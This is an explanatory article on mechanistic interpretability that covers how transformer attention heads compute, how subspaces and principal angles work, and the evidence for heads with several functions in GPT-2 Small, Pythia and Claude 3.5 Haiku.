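# Attention heads with several functions, and whether orthogonal subspaces keep the functions apart

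## How an attention head works, and what a subspace is

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each position in the text, an attention head selects some earlier positions and copies information from them into the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have named many heads after the one job each seemed to do, but many heads appear to do other, unrelated jobs as well.

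One possible explanation of how a head could do several jobs without mixing them up is that each job uses its own subspace, a set of directions inside the head's vectors, and the subspaces are at right angles to one another. Whether this can work depends on what a head computes.

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and researchers know it well. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token. Each head reads from this vector and adds a result back to it. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component, do the same but work on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication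 channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to another.

### From scores to output

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has four matrices. Three of them have 64 rows and 768 columns, and they shrink the vector to 64 numbers:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value, and their length, 64, is the head dimension. Roughly, the query encodes what to look for from position $i$, the key encodes what position $j$ offers as a match, and the value encodes what the head will copy if it attends to $j$. The head scores each position up to and including $i$ with a dot product, scaled down by the square root of the head dimension:

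$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head then takes the weighted average of the values. Its fourth matrix, with 768 rows and 64 columns, expands the result to full size, and the head adds this output to the residual stream at position $i$:

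$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

(A real model also rescales each vector before the head reads it, and adds constant terms. Elhage and colleagues fold nearly all of this into the neighbouring matrices, so the equations omit it.)

The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position that scores 5 points above another gets about 148 times its weight. Because the weights must add up to one, a head always has to attend to something. Heads with no suitable target often put most of their weight on the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, so they copy very little.

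Substituting the first set of equations into the others shows that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first product the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. To separate the two, they imagine running the model once to record the attention weights and again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of its inputs, because the only nonlinear step in a head is computing the attention weights.

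It also follows that the individual coordinates of a query or key have no meaning of their own. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys together leaves every score the same. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, describes such a rotation as a change in the head's internal bookkeeping. So if a head did set aside half of its 64 dimensions for one job, those 32 dimensions could lie at any angle to the coordinate axes, and a researcher would have to find them rather than assume they were coordinates 1 to 32.

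### Rank

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ each have 768 rows and 768 columns, but everything that passes through them squeezes through 64 numbers on the way. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can span, and the squeeze caps the rank of both circuits at 64. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, makes the cap visible. It rewrites the unscaled score as a sum of at most 64 terms:

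$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, (a_n \cdot x_i)(b_n \cdot x_j)$$

Each term is the product of a fixed strength $\sigma_n$, the component of $x_i$ (the current position) along direction $a_n$, and the component of $x_j$ (the earlier position) along direction $b_n$. A term contributes a lot only when both components are large. The directions $a_n$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $b_n$. On the query side, the head cannot detect anything in the other 704 dimensions of the residual stream.

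A head's 64 dimensions are few compared with 768, but many compared with a neuron in an MLP, which has rank 1 because it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting heads, uses this contrast to explain why heads are harder to interpret than neurons. The contrast is also why it makes sense to ask about subspaces inside a head.

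### A picture of subspaces

Suppose the origin is a corner of a room at floor level. The floor is a two-dimensional subspace because adding or stretching arrows that start at the corner and lie on the floor always gives an arrow at floor level. The vertical edge that rises from the corner is a one-dimensional subspace. The edge and the floor are orthogonal because every arrow along the edge is at right angles to every arrow on the floor. A point in the room can therefore store both a height and a floor position, and changing the height does not change the floor position.

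Now suppose the edge is replaced with a pole that leans out of the corner. The pole and floor still meet only at the corner, so they are linearly independent, and anyone who knows the pole's angle can work out both stored quantities exactly. But a simple dot product with a direction on the floor now also picks up the pole's shadow, and this contamination is called interference. It grows as the pole leans further and disappears only when the pole stands upright.

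The floor and a wall look perpendicular, but they are not orthogonal as subspaces, because both contain the edge where they meet. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line. In a head's 64-dimensional query space, the dimensions of mutually orthogonal subspaces can add up to at most 64.

Subspaces can overlap partially, and Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measure the overlap with principal angles in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on. For the floor and the wall, the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The sum of the squared cosines is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and equals their dimension when they coincide,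 so the floor and the wall score 1 out of 2. Two 64-dimensional subspaces placed at random in 768 dimensions score 64 × 64 / 768 on average, or about 5.3 out of 64, so unrelated subspaces in a large space are mostly, but not exactly, orthogonal.

Interpretability researchers first used this geometry to describe communication between heads. Each head reads from small subspaces of the residual stream and writes to another, and Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can therefore easily avoid interfering with one another. But they cannot all have fully separate subspaces, because 144 heads with 64 output dimensions each would need 9,216 dimensions, and the stream has 768. Wang examined weights from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families and found that 70–89% of head pairs align either far more or far less than chance would produce. Training evidently does arrange subspaces between heads,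 but whether it also arranges them between the functions of a single head is a separate question.

### Previous-token heads, skip-trigrams and induction

A previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token to the current position. Later heads use this information.

A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form A … B → C, in which the head attends from the current token B back to an earlier token A and raises the probability of C. Elhage and colleagues identified such patterns directly from the weights of models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. For instance, a head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The same head must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it attends to "keep" in both cases and the OV circuit acts only on that token,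 without access to the current one. Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and report seeing them often.

Induction is the more powerful behaviour. Given a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and predicts that B will come next. It takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head writes into the residual stream at B the information that the preceding token was A.
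2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that encodes the current token, A.
3. Its key at B draws on what the previous-token head wrote, so that key also encodes A. Query and key match, and B gets a high score.
4. The OV circuit copies B's identity to the current position and raises the probability of B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example of a text that starts "The cat sat on the mat" and later returns to "The cat". Induction heads then push the model towards "sat on the mat". The rule works the same way whichever tokens are repeated, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English cannot help.

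Skip-trigrams and induction need very different numbers of dimensions in a head. A skip-trigram needs one dimension in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. Induction needs many in each because it has to match any token and copy any token. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked in an 18-layer model for two distinct populations of attention behaviours, narrow ones that copy a single dimension and broad ones that copy many, but found that the number of dimensions copied varied smoothly. They present the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a head's functions need not use any standard number of dimensions.

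### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the model's vector space, so a dot product with that direction measures how strongly the property is present. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks down attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. In one example, the text mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later stops after "Aunt Mary", and the model completes it with "Sue". Two separate matches raised the score: "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an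 aunt or uncle", contributed little. So QK circuits in a production model can make at least two comparisons at once, though here both served the same purpose.

A neuron or head is polysemantic if it has two or more unrelated functions, and monosemantic if it has one. A polysemantic neuron writes in the same direction whatever input activates it, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish between its functions. A head can write different results in different directions, and Luger and colleagues note that a later component can then distinguish between them using that head's output alone.

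Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. GPT-2 Small distinguishes about 50,000 tokens in a residual stream of 768 dimensions, which has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. The overlap between directions causes some interference between features.

Researchers ablate a component by removing or replacing its output, or a head's attention pattern, and seeing what the model then does worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such tests on heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry is one feature.

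### One label per head, and the doubts about it

Labelling heads by job worked well at first, largely because researchers studied one narrow task at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the standard example, examines how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word after a sentence says that John and Mary went to the shops and John gave a bottle of milk to. The circuit for this task has 26 heads in 7 categories, according to a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work. Yamagiwa and colleagues still used the category names in 2026 to annotate a wiring diagram of the whole model.

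Testing a head on sentences about John and Mary can reveal only what it does on such sentences, so the resulting label depends on the prompts as much as on the head. Kamath and colleagues name heads by their role on the prompt under study, and do not generally expect that to be the only role on a broader range of text. Luger and colleagues found that a head known for tracking line width also links the two halves of a year such as 1776.

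Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had raised this suspicion before that finding, as problem 4.15 in a list of open problems. The problem is to build a toy model, a network small enough to understand in full, of a polysemantic head. This means finding a task where a model does better by using one head for different things on different inputs, then working out how the model represents those things and deals with the interference between them. Nanda recommended starting with a large collection of skip-trigrams. If each takes one dimension of the head, a head of dimension 64 can hold at most 64 of them at right angles, and any more would have to overlap with others.

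## When a head counts as having several functions

The number of functions a head has depends on how broadly we define a function. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a set of research notes on the Alignment Forum, ties monosemanticity to "a single concept", but concepts can also be broad or narrow. A head that copies both French and German words has one function if copying is a single concept, and two if copying French and copying German are separate concepts.

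In an online discussion in 2023, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gave the example of a researcher who labels a neuron a golden retriever detector. The neuron later turns out to detect U-shaped floppy ears, so it also responds to several other kinds of dog. It had one function all along, and the researcher had described it wrongly. A neuron that responded to golden retrievers and parking meters would have two functions, because no better description would cover both.

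The same reasoning gives a working definition for heads. A function is a rule for where the head attends and what it copies from there. A head has several functions if describing what it does on the full range of text the model reads takes at least two such rules, and no single rule makes the same predictions except by listing those rules. By this standard, induction is one function, because a single rule replaces the token-by-token list (at "cat", attend to whatever followed the last "cat", and so on). "Attends to relevant tokens" doesn't qualify as a single rule, because it fits almost any head and doesn't predict which token the head will attend to.

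The full range of text matters because a narrow sample can hide most of what a component does. Olah recalls that in Anthropic's early days he studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions. He found interesting patterns at once, but when he went back to ordinary training text, all the components he thought he had explained were also doing other things, which were often their main function.

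One function can also take up much more of a head than another. Olah notes that a monosemantic head is hard to tell from a slightly polysemantic one with a strong main function, since the minor function may hardly show up in a sample. He thinks the difference is small for many purposes, because the minor functions of a mostly monosemantic head interfere only mildly with the main one, and an analysis that ignores them is still broadly right. It would be much worse to find a neuron that seems to detect numbers divisible by seven and then learn that it responds more strongly to something else. Olah guesses, partly from toy models, that sufficiently important functions each have their own head if the model has enough capacity, and that less important functions increasingly share heads.

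### The dispute over induction heads

Olah moderately disagreed with the claim that induction heads also do an unspecified amount of other work through other mechanisms. He thought that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case of a head with one function. He based this on informally looking at what such heads do on many random pieces of text, which he said he had not done rigorously.

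*Some common confusion about induction heads* presents the other side at more length. It draws on six months of research at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and mainly criticises the random-token test that Olsson and colleagues use to identify induction heads. A head that does something complicated on natural text might fall back on induction on random tokens, where little else works. Its high score would then show that it can do induction, but would be little evidence of what it usually does.

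Four heads in GPT-2 Small are in the top 10% on both of the usual induction measures, which are how much a head attends to the right token and how much it raises that token's probability. But only two of the four have the label "induction head" in the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. The other two are "name movers", which attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name. This is not induction, because "Mary" did not follow an earlier "to". So these two heads seem to follow one rule on random tokens and another on the sentence. A broader rule, such as "copy the earlier token that is due next", would cover both cases, but it is too vague to predict much without specifying how the head determines which token is due.

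Other apparent exceptions are better described as induction with looser matching. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also track words across translations of the same sentence, which no test on random tokens could reveal. Luger and colleagues later found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match across languages, antonyms and kinship terms, and they traced one match in a poem in detail. The head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction is impossible here because "gleam" had not occurred before. But the query contains a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matches these sounds instead of tokens, and its OV circuit then copies the line break exactly as it would in literal induction.

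An experiment at Redwood Research, which the critics cited, is also stronger evidence for revising a head's description than for giving it a second function. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The test passages ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. When the researchers gave the two heads input from an unrelated text, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the inputs used in the textbook account of induction: the token itself for queries and values, and the previous-token head's output for keys. This reversed only 35% of the increase.

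A refined account recovered nearly 90%. In it, the heads can match on the last three tokens instead of one, and they also read the output of first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. These are still ways of doing induction, so the textbook account had been too narrow. The researchers had picked passages where induction was likely to help, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether the heads do other work. The critic who had brought up the experiment later agreed that it did not bear on that question.

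So neither side had a systematic survey of what induction heads do on ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the textbook account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

### Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers first identified both heads through a single task. Luger and colleagues then studied the heads across a broad range of text and reached opposite conclusions about the two.

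The first is the line-width head, described in an Anthropic interpretability study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The study examines how a model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model uses the width of earlier lines and its position in the current line to work out how much room is left. The head, in an early layer, helps measure the width by attending from one line break to the previous one.

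The head has two other behaviours on ordinary text. The model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the years 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from the second piece to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

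This evidence comes from token patterns, meaning which tokens attend to which. It shows what a head does on real text, including behaviours nobody thought to test for, but it does not show whether two patterns are really different. The years and the words could both follow one rule, "attend from the second piece of a split unit to the first", which would give the head two functions instead of three. Luger and colleagues point out the general problem that different-looking tokens can produce similar activations, so three apparent behaviours may be a single computation.

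Token patterns can also hide a behaviour altogether. Another Haiku head tends to attend between a place and something that does not belong with it. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This looks like noise from the tokens alone, because the head was responding to features related to Zambia that an earlier head had written into the residual stream at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

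Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to see whether the line-width head's behaviours also differ inside the head. PCA finds the directions in which a set of high-dimensional points spreads out most, so that the points can be plotted in two or three dimensions. The researchers collected the pairs of positions for which the head's output was largest and recorded three vectors for each pair: the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the output $A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$. They then ran PCA on each kind of vector separately and coloured the points by simple rules about tokens, such as "the key is 1 and the query is a three-digit number right after it".

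Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots. The colours came from the tokens and were not used in the PCA, so the PCA could not have produced the match between colours and clusters on its own. This match counts against merging years with words, and it made Luger and colleagues "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic.

However, they use PCA to find hypotheses rather than test them, because it can mislead in two ways. PCA picks the directions in which the vectors vary most, and these need not affect the attention scores. If two groups of queries differ only in a direction that no key uses, they form two clusters but get the same scores. Two functions may also be separable only in low-variance directions that the plot leaves out. Choosing the pairs with the largest outputs also tends to exclude weak behaviours.

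Distinct clusters can also share a subspace. For example, three tight clusters at −1, 0 and 1 on a line are easy to tell apart even though they share their only dimension. The plots therefore support the claim that this head has several functions, but do not show that the functions occupy orthogonal subspaces.

Even a clearly separate function can be hard to describe correctly. The attention patterns suggested that the head links the halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. The features behind individual examples were consistent with this, with one for "1" in the key and one for the three-digit ending in the query. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that the earlier evidence had not shown. By the definition above, this narrows the rule for years without adding a function.

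The second case, the answer-selection head, sits in a middle layer. Kamath and colleagues had found a small group of such heads by asking Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads attend to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature in the key matches a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. When they suppressed the "correct answer" feature on B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. They also found that a constant term in the query gives these heads some tendency to attend to correct answers at all times, which suggested that the heads do more than answer multiple-choice questions. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses the name for any head that has attending to the correct answer as "at least one mechanism", so a head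 with this label may have one function or several.

Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the ordinary text examples with the strongest responses. Some examples involved classifying the sentiment of a passage, and others involved a dialogue between two speakers. The token patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which they say is typical of heads in middle layers. PCA did not help, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. A head with one broad function would be expected to produce a cloud without clusters, but so would a head whose several functions overlap in the directions of greatest variance.

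In every example they examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit matched a key feature meaning roughly "this is the relevant content" with a query feature meaning "about to produce content of that kind". But the specific features differed completely from case to case. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one function, or many functions that follow the same pattern.

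### Comparing features after projection

Luger and colleagues tried to decide between these possibilities by looking at what the head's key matrix does to different features. Let $f$ and $g$ be the directions of two features in the residual stream. The key matrix turns them into $W_K f$ and $W_K g$, and the cosine of the angle between the results measures how similar they are as keys:

$$\cos(W_K f,\, W_K g) = \frac{(W_K f)\cdot(W_K g)}{\lVert W_K f\rVert\,\lVert W_K g\rVert}$$

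Two features can be orthogonal in the residual stream and still produce the same key. Suppose the stream is two-dimensional, with features $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$, and the key matrix $W_K$ has the single row $(1, 1)$. Both keys then equal 1. Whenever $W_K f = W_K g$, every query gives the two features the same score, so the head cannot attend to one more than the other.

Something close to this happens in the answer-selection head. The features whose keys were most similar to the "correct answer" key also marked content as relevant, but they were active in much broader contexts than multiple-choice questions. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them close together, and the query matrix does the same to features on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most similar to a year feature after projection were all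 about years, so that head's matrices do not seem to merge its behaviours.

The comparison is more direct than PCA because it uses the head's own weights and a large dictionary of features, but it has weaknesses. With a dictionary this large, some features will always look close. Luger and colleagues use ten million features, and among ten million random directions in a 64-dimensional key space, the nearest neighbour of any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.6. The evidence therefore depends on whether the neighbours have related meanings, which a person has to judge. The cosine also treats all directions in the key space alike, so two keys may be similar overall and still differ in the one direction that the queries use.

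Keeping features apart is only weak evidence that a head has several functions. An induction head follows a single rule, yet its key matrix keeps thousands of features apart. The head must give "cat" and "dog" different keys, for example, or it could not tell which one to match. Merging features is good evidence that a head has one function, provided that the OV circuit also treats those features alike.

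Similarity can also mislead for linguistic reasons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares activations for words in different senses in eight models and finds that measures of overlap partly reflect the shared word form, including in the outputs of attention heads. A head that responds to the token "bank" in text about both rivers and finance may seem to combine two unrelated meanings when it is detecting a single token.

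Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they say they are not fully convinced. They had studied only a handful of examples in detail, and these fit the same loose template. They had no description precise enough to check against every example in a dataset. Under the definition above, their conclusion remains provisional until someone provides such a description.

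### Removing a head, and splitting one

A simpler way to count a head's functions is to ablate it. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) does this in image models by setting a head's queries, keys and values to zero and measuring how much worse the model distinguishes features such as colour and shape. The head counts as polysemantic if the effect exceeds a chosen threshold for more than one feature.

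This is easy to automate, but the count depends on the threshold, and the method cannot distinguish several functions from one broad function. A head that copied whole descriptions of objects would affect both colour and shape, and so count as polysemantic even though one rule describes it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the related point about language models that ablation shows that a head is important but not what function it serves.

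Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test. For the line-width head, a researcher would have to find weights for three new attention heads, one for years, one for split words and one for line breaks, whose outputs add up to the original head's output:

$$h_i \approx h_i^{\text{years}} + h_i^{\text{words}} + h_i^{\text{lines}}$$

This test is more demanding than finding clusters, because the three parts have to account for everything the head does. If their sum failed to match the original head on some texts, that would suggest researchers had missed a function or described one wrongly. Each new head would also have to attend and copy on its own, and researchers could check each one separately on new text. Luger and colleagues propose the test as future work, and they eventually want a procedure that splits any head automatically.

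One difficulty is that the softmax forces each of the new heads to attend to something even where its behaviour does not apply. In a text without years, the head for years would have to attend to the first token or another position where its attention does no harm. Luger and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the right units may resemble attention heads with a modified nonlinearity or a different head dimension.

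A single head may also be the wrong unit to analyze. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weights of a whole attention layer into interpretable parts and finds that most of them span several heads. If the line-width head also shares its functions with other heads, splitting it alone could produce three fragments of functions.

Even a successful split would not establish how many functions a head has, because a head with only one function can also be split. An induction head could be split into one head for names and another for all other tokens, which together might reproduce the original very well. Luger and colleagues criticise existing methods for a similar fault. These methods build an attention layer's output from parts that each write in a single direction, so they break copying induction into many pieces when it may be better to treat it as one behaviour. A split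 is therefore evidence of several functions only if the parts have no simple rule in common. Luger and colleagues suspect that a good method would divide the line-width head into three and leave the answer-selection head whole, as a single function that needs many dimensions.

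## Evidence that heads in language models have several functions

Researchers reported heads with several functions well before the work on the line-width head. The detailed cases from 2023 concern single heads in fairly small models, and a 2024 survey estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several functions. Later studies cover larger models, and one of them gives reason to doubt how much the usual tests can establish about a head's function.

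### A head with three behaviours

In 2023, three researchers mentored by Nanda and Lee Sharkey studied head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a four-layer transformer without MLPs. Earlier work had studied how this model completes docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to Python functions. The head acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and as a rough previous-token head in another.

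To see what the head does more generally, the researchers collected about 5 million rows of attention weights from 5,000 passages of web text and code in the model's training data. A row is the set of weights from one position to all the positions it can attend to. A program assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention. The most common behaviour was attention to the last few tokens. The second largest group was rows in which the head was inactive, with its attention on the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and the third was rows that fitted no category.

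Many of the rows without a category still followed a pattern. When the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows had no category. The researchers believed most of these followed a rule they had not given the program, in which the head attends from an indented line break to an earlier line break with a bigger indentation. They also found that the current token does not determine which behaviour occurs.

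Attention patterns alone do not show that a behaviour affects the model's predictions, so the researchers wrote code-like prompts with an obvious next token for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour occurs, they then forced the head to attend only to the start token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before | After | Average probability of correct token, before | After |
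|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions had little effect, so the damage came from losing what the head did at one particular position. In the induction prompts, for example, redirecting attention lowered the probability of the correct token by about 20 percentage points at the position where induction occurs, but by less than 5 at other positions.

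This is good evidence that the head has at least two functions. Attending to the last few tokens depends on position, whereas induction depends on which tokens have occurred before, and it is hard to think of a rule that predicts both without listing them. The evidence for a third function is weaker. In one induction prompt, the current token was an indented line break, so induction and the indentation behaviour may overlap.

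The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the large drops do not measure how often the model depends on the head in ordinary text. They suggested that using one head for many purposes saves parameters, but made no meaningful progress in explaining how the head implements its behaviours. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the behaviours use separate subspaces.

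### Succession and acronyms

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that promote the next item in an ordered list, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They used eight kinds of list, including numbers, months and letters. For each token, they calculated from a head's weights which tokens in the same list it would promote if it attended only to that token. They counted a head as a successor head if it promoted the next item most strongly for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

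They then looked at what the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B does on ordinary text. This head, L12H0, is in layer 12 of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. At each position they replaced the head's output with its average, using a method intended to isolate the head's direct effect on the prediction, and measured how much the loss rose. They sorted the positions where the head had helped into four behaviours:

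- **Succession:** the correct next token is the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attends most.
- **Acronyms:** the correct token is an acronym, and its last letter is the first letter of the token to which the head attends most.
- **Copying:** the correct token has already occurred in the text and is one of the five to which the head attends most.
- **Greater-than:** the correct token comes later in an ordered list than one of the most attended tokens, but is not its immediate successor.

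Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for 33.1%, and the other 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. In the examples where the head helped most, it raised the probability of "15" after "low-dose administration of 14- and", which is succession, and of "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", which is the start of an acronym.

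The four behaviours probably reflect fewer than four functions. Gould and colleagues found that the head's OV circuit generally favours later items in a list over earlier ones, so after "first" it promotes "third" to some extent as well as "second". A single rule of promoting later items, and the next one most, would cover both succession and greater-than. Copying was also negligible in the cases where this head contributed more to the correct token than any other head did. That leaves succession and acronyms, and no simple rule seems to cover both.

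The evidence is stronger for the head's succession behaviour than for its acronym behaviour. The weights alone show that the head performs succession, and tests on text support this. The evidence for the acronym behaviour comes only from the tests on text, and its definition checks only one letter, so some matches could be coincidences. But acronyms made up a noticeable share of the head's useful work, and Gould and colleagues called the combination the cleanest example of polysemantic behaviour yet identified in a large language model.

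They also noticed that the two behaviours can apply to the same text. After "the First Limited Corporation", for example, the next token could be "Second" or the acronym "FLC". This overlap surprised them because earlier research on superposition had led them to expect a component's unrelated functions to occur in completely different contexts. The context therefore does not always rule out one of the head's two functions.

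### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small

Case studies cannot show how common heads with several functions are, because researchers choose heads that already look interesting. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) instead examined every head in GPT-2 Small.

They trained one sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 12 layers. Its input was the weighted average of values from each head in the layer, before the output matrix expands it. The averages from the 12 heads sit side by side in a vector of 768 numbers, so each feature's direction $d_f$ also divides into 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. The share of feature $f$ that belongs to head $k$ is

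$$r_{f,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{f,k} \rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{12} \lVert d_{f,m} \rVert}$$

One of the features that the researchers assigned to head 7.9 had a share of 0.49 in that head, whereas a feature spread evenly over the layer would have a share of about 0.08 in each head.

Kissane and colleagues manually inspected the ten features with the largest shares for each head. They looked at the passages where each feature was most active, the tokens the layer had drawn on and the next tokens the feature promoted. If all ten features were closely related, the head was a candidate for having a single function; otherwise, they were evidence that it had several.

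Only 14 of the 144 heads qualified as having a single function. Head 8.1, for example, seems to detect prepositions such as "with" and "from" and make them more likely to occur again. All ten features of head 6.9 concerned induction. The other 130 heads are 90.3% of the total, which Kissane and colleagues give as "about 90%" in one place and "at least 90%" in another.

The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. The researchers made artificial prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 separately. Ablating head 10.2 changed the loss most in both tasks. The two behaviours have little in common, since the link characters need not have appeared earlier in the text. This supports the method's result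 for head 10.2, but the researchers did not report the same check for the other 129 heads.

### How firm the 90% figure is

The figure depends on how broadly the person inspecting the features defines a function. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general context and promote words related to it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers acknowledged that it could be a single-function "context" head. Features for induction on different tokens, by contrast, counted as one function. Both choices are defensible, but the second uses a broader definition of a function.

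Besides the 14 candidates, 8 heads had only one or two features that did not fit. A slightly looser standard that counted these as single-function heads would lower the polysemantic share from 90% to 85%. Another 4 heads had features in exactly two categories, so the heads counted as polysemantic range from those with two apparent functions to those with many.

The method can also underestimate or overestimate the share of heads with several functions. A head whose top ten features are all related may have other functions further down the list. But an annotator may also miss the pattern that connects ten features, or the autoencoder may have learned a misleading feature. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret between 60% and 97%, depending on the layer. Relatedness is harder to judge when a person can't make sense of four features in ten. The survey therefore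 does not justify "at least", because the true share could be lower as well as higher.

The ranking selects the features that belong most exclusively to a head, which are not necessarily those that the head writes most often or that matter most to the model. A head's main function could be missing from its top ten if other heads share that function. The features also describe only what the layer writes and do not explain the QK circuit. A function, as defined here, includes a rule for where the head attends.

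A later survey had the opposite limitation, because it measured only where heads attend. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels. He divided it into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, or to content words at least 65 tokens back. He excluded the attention that heads place on certain tokens when they have nothing to copy, which was about 60% of the total.

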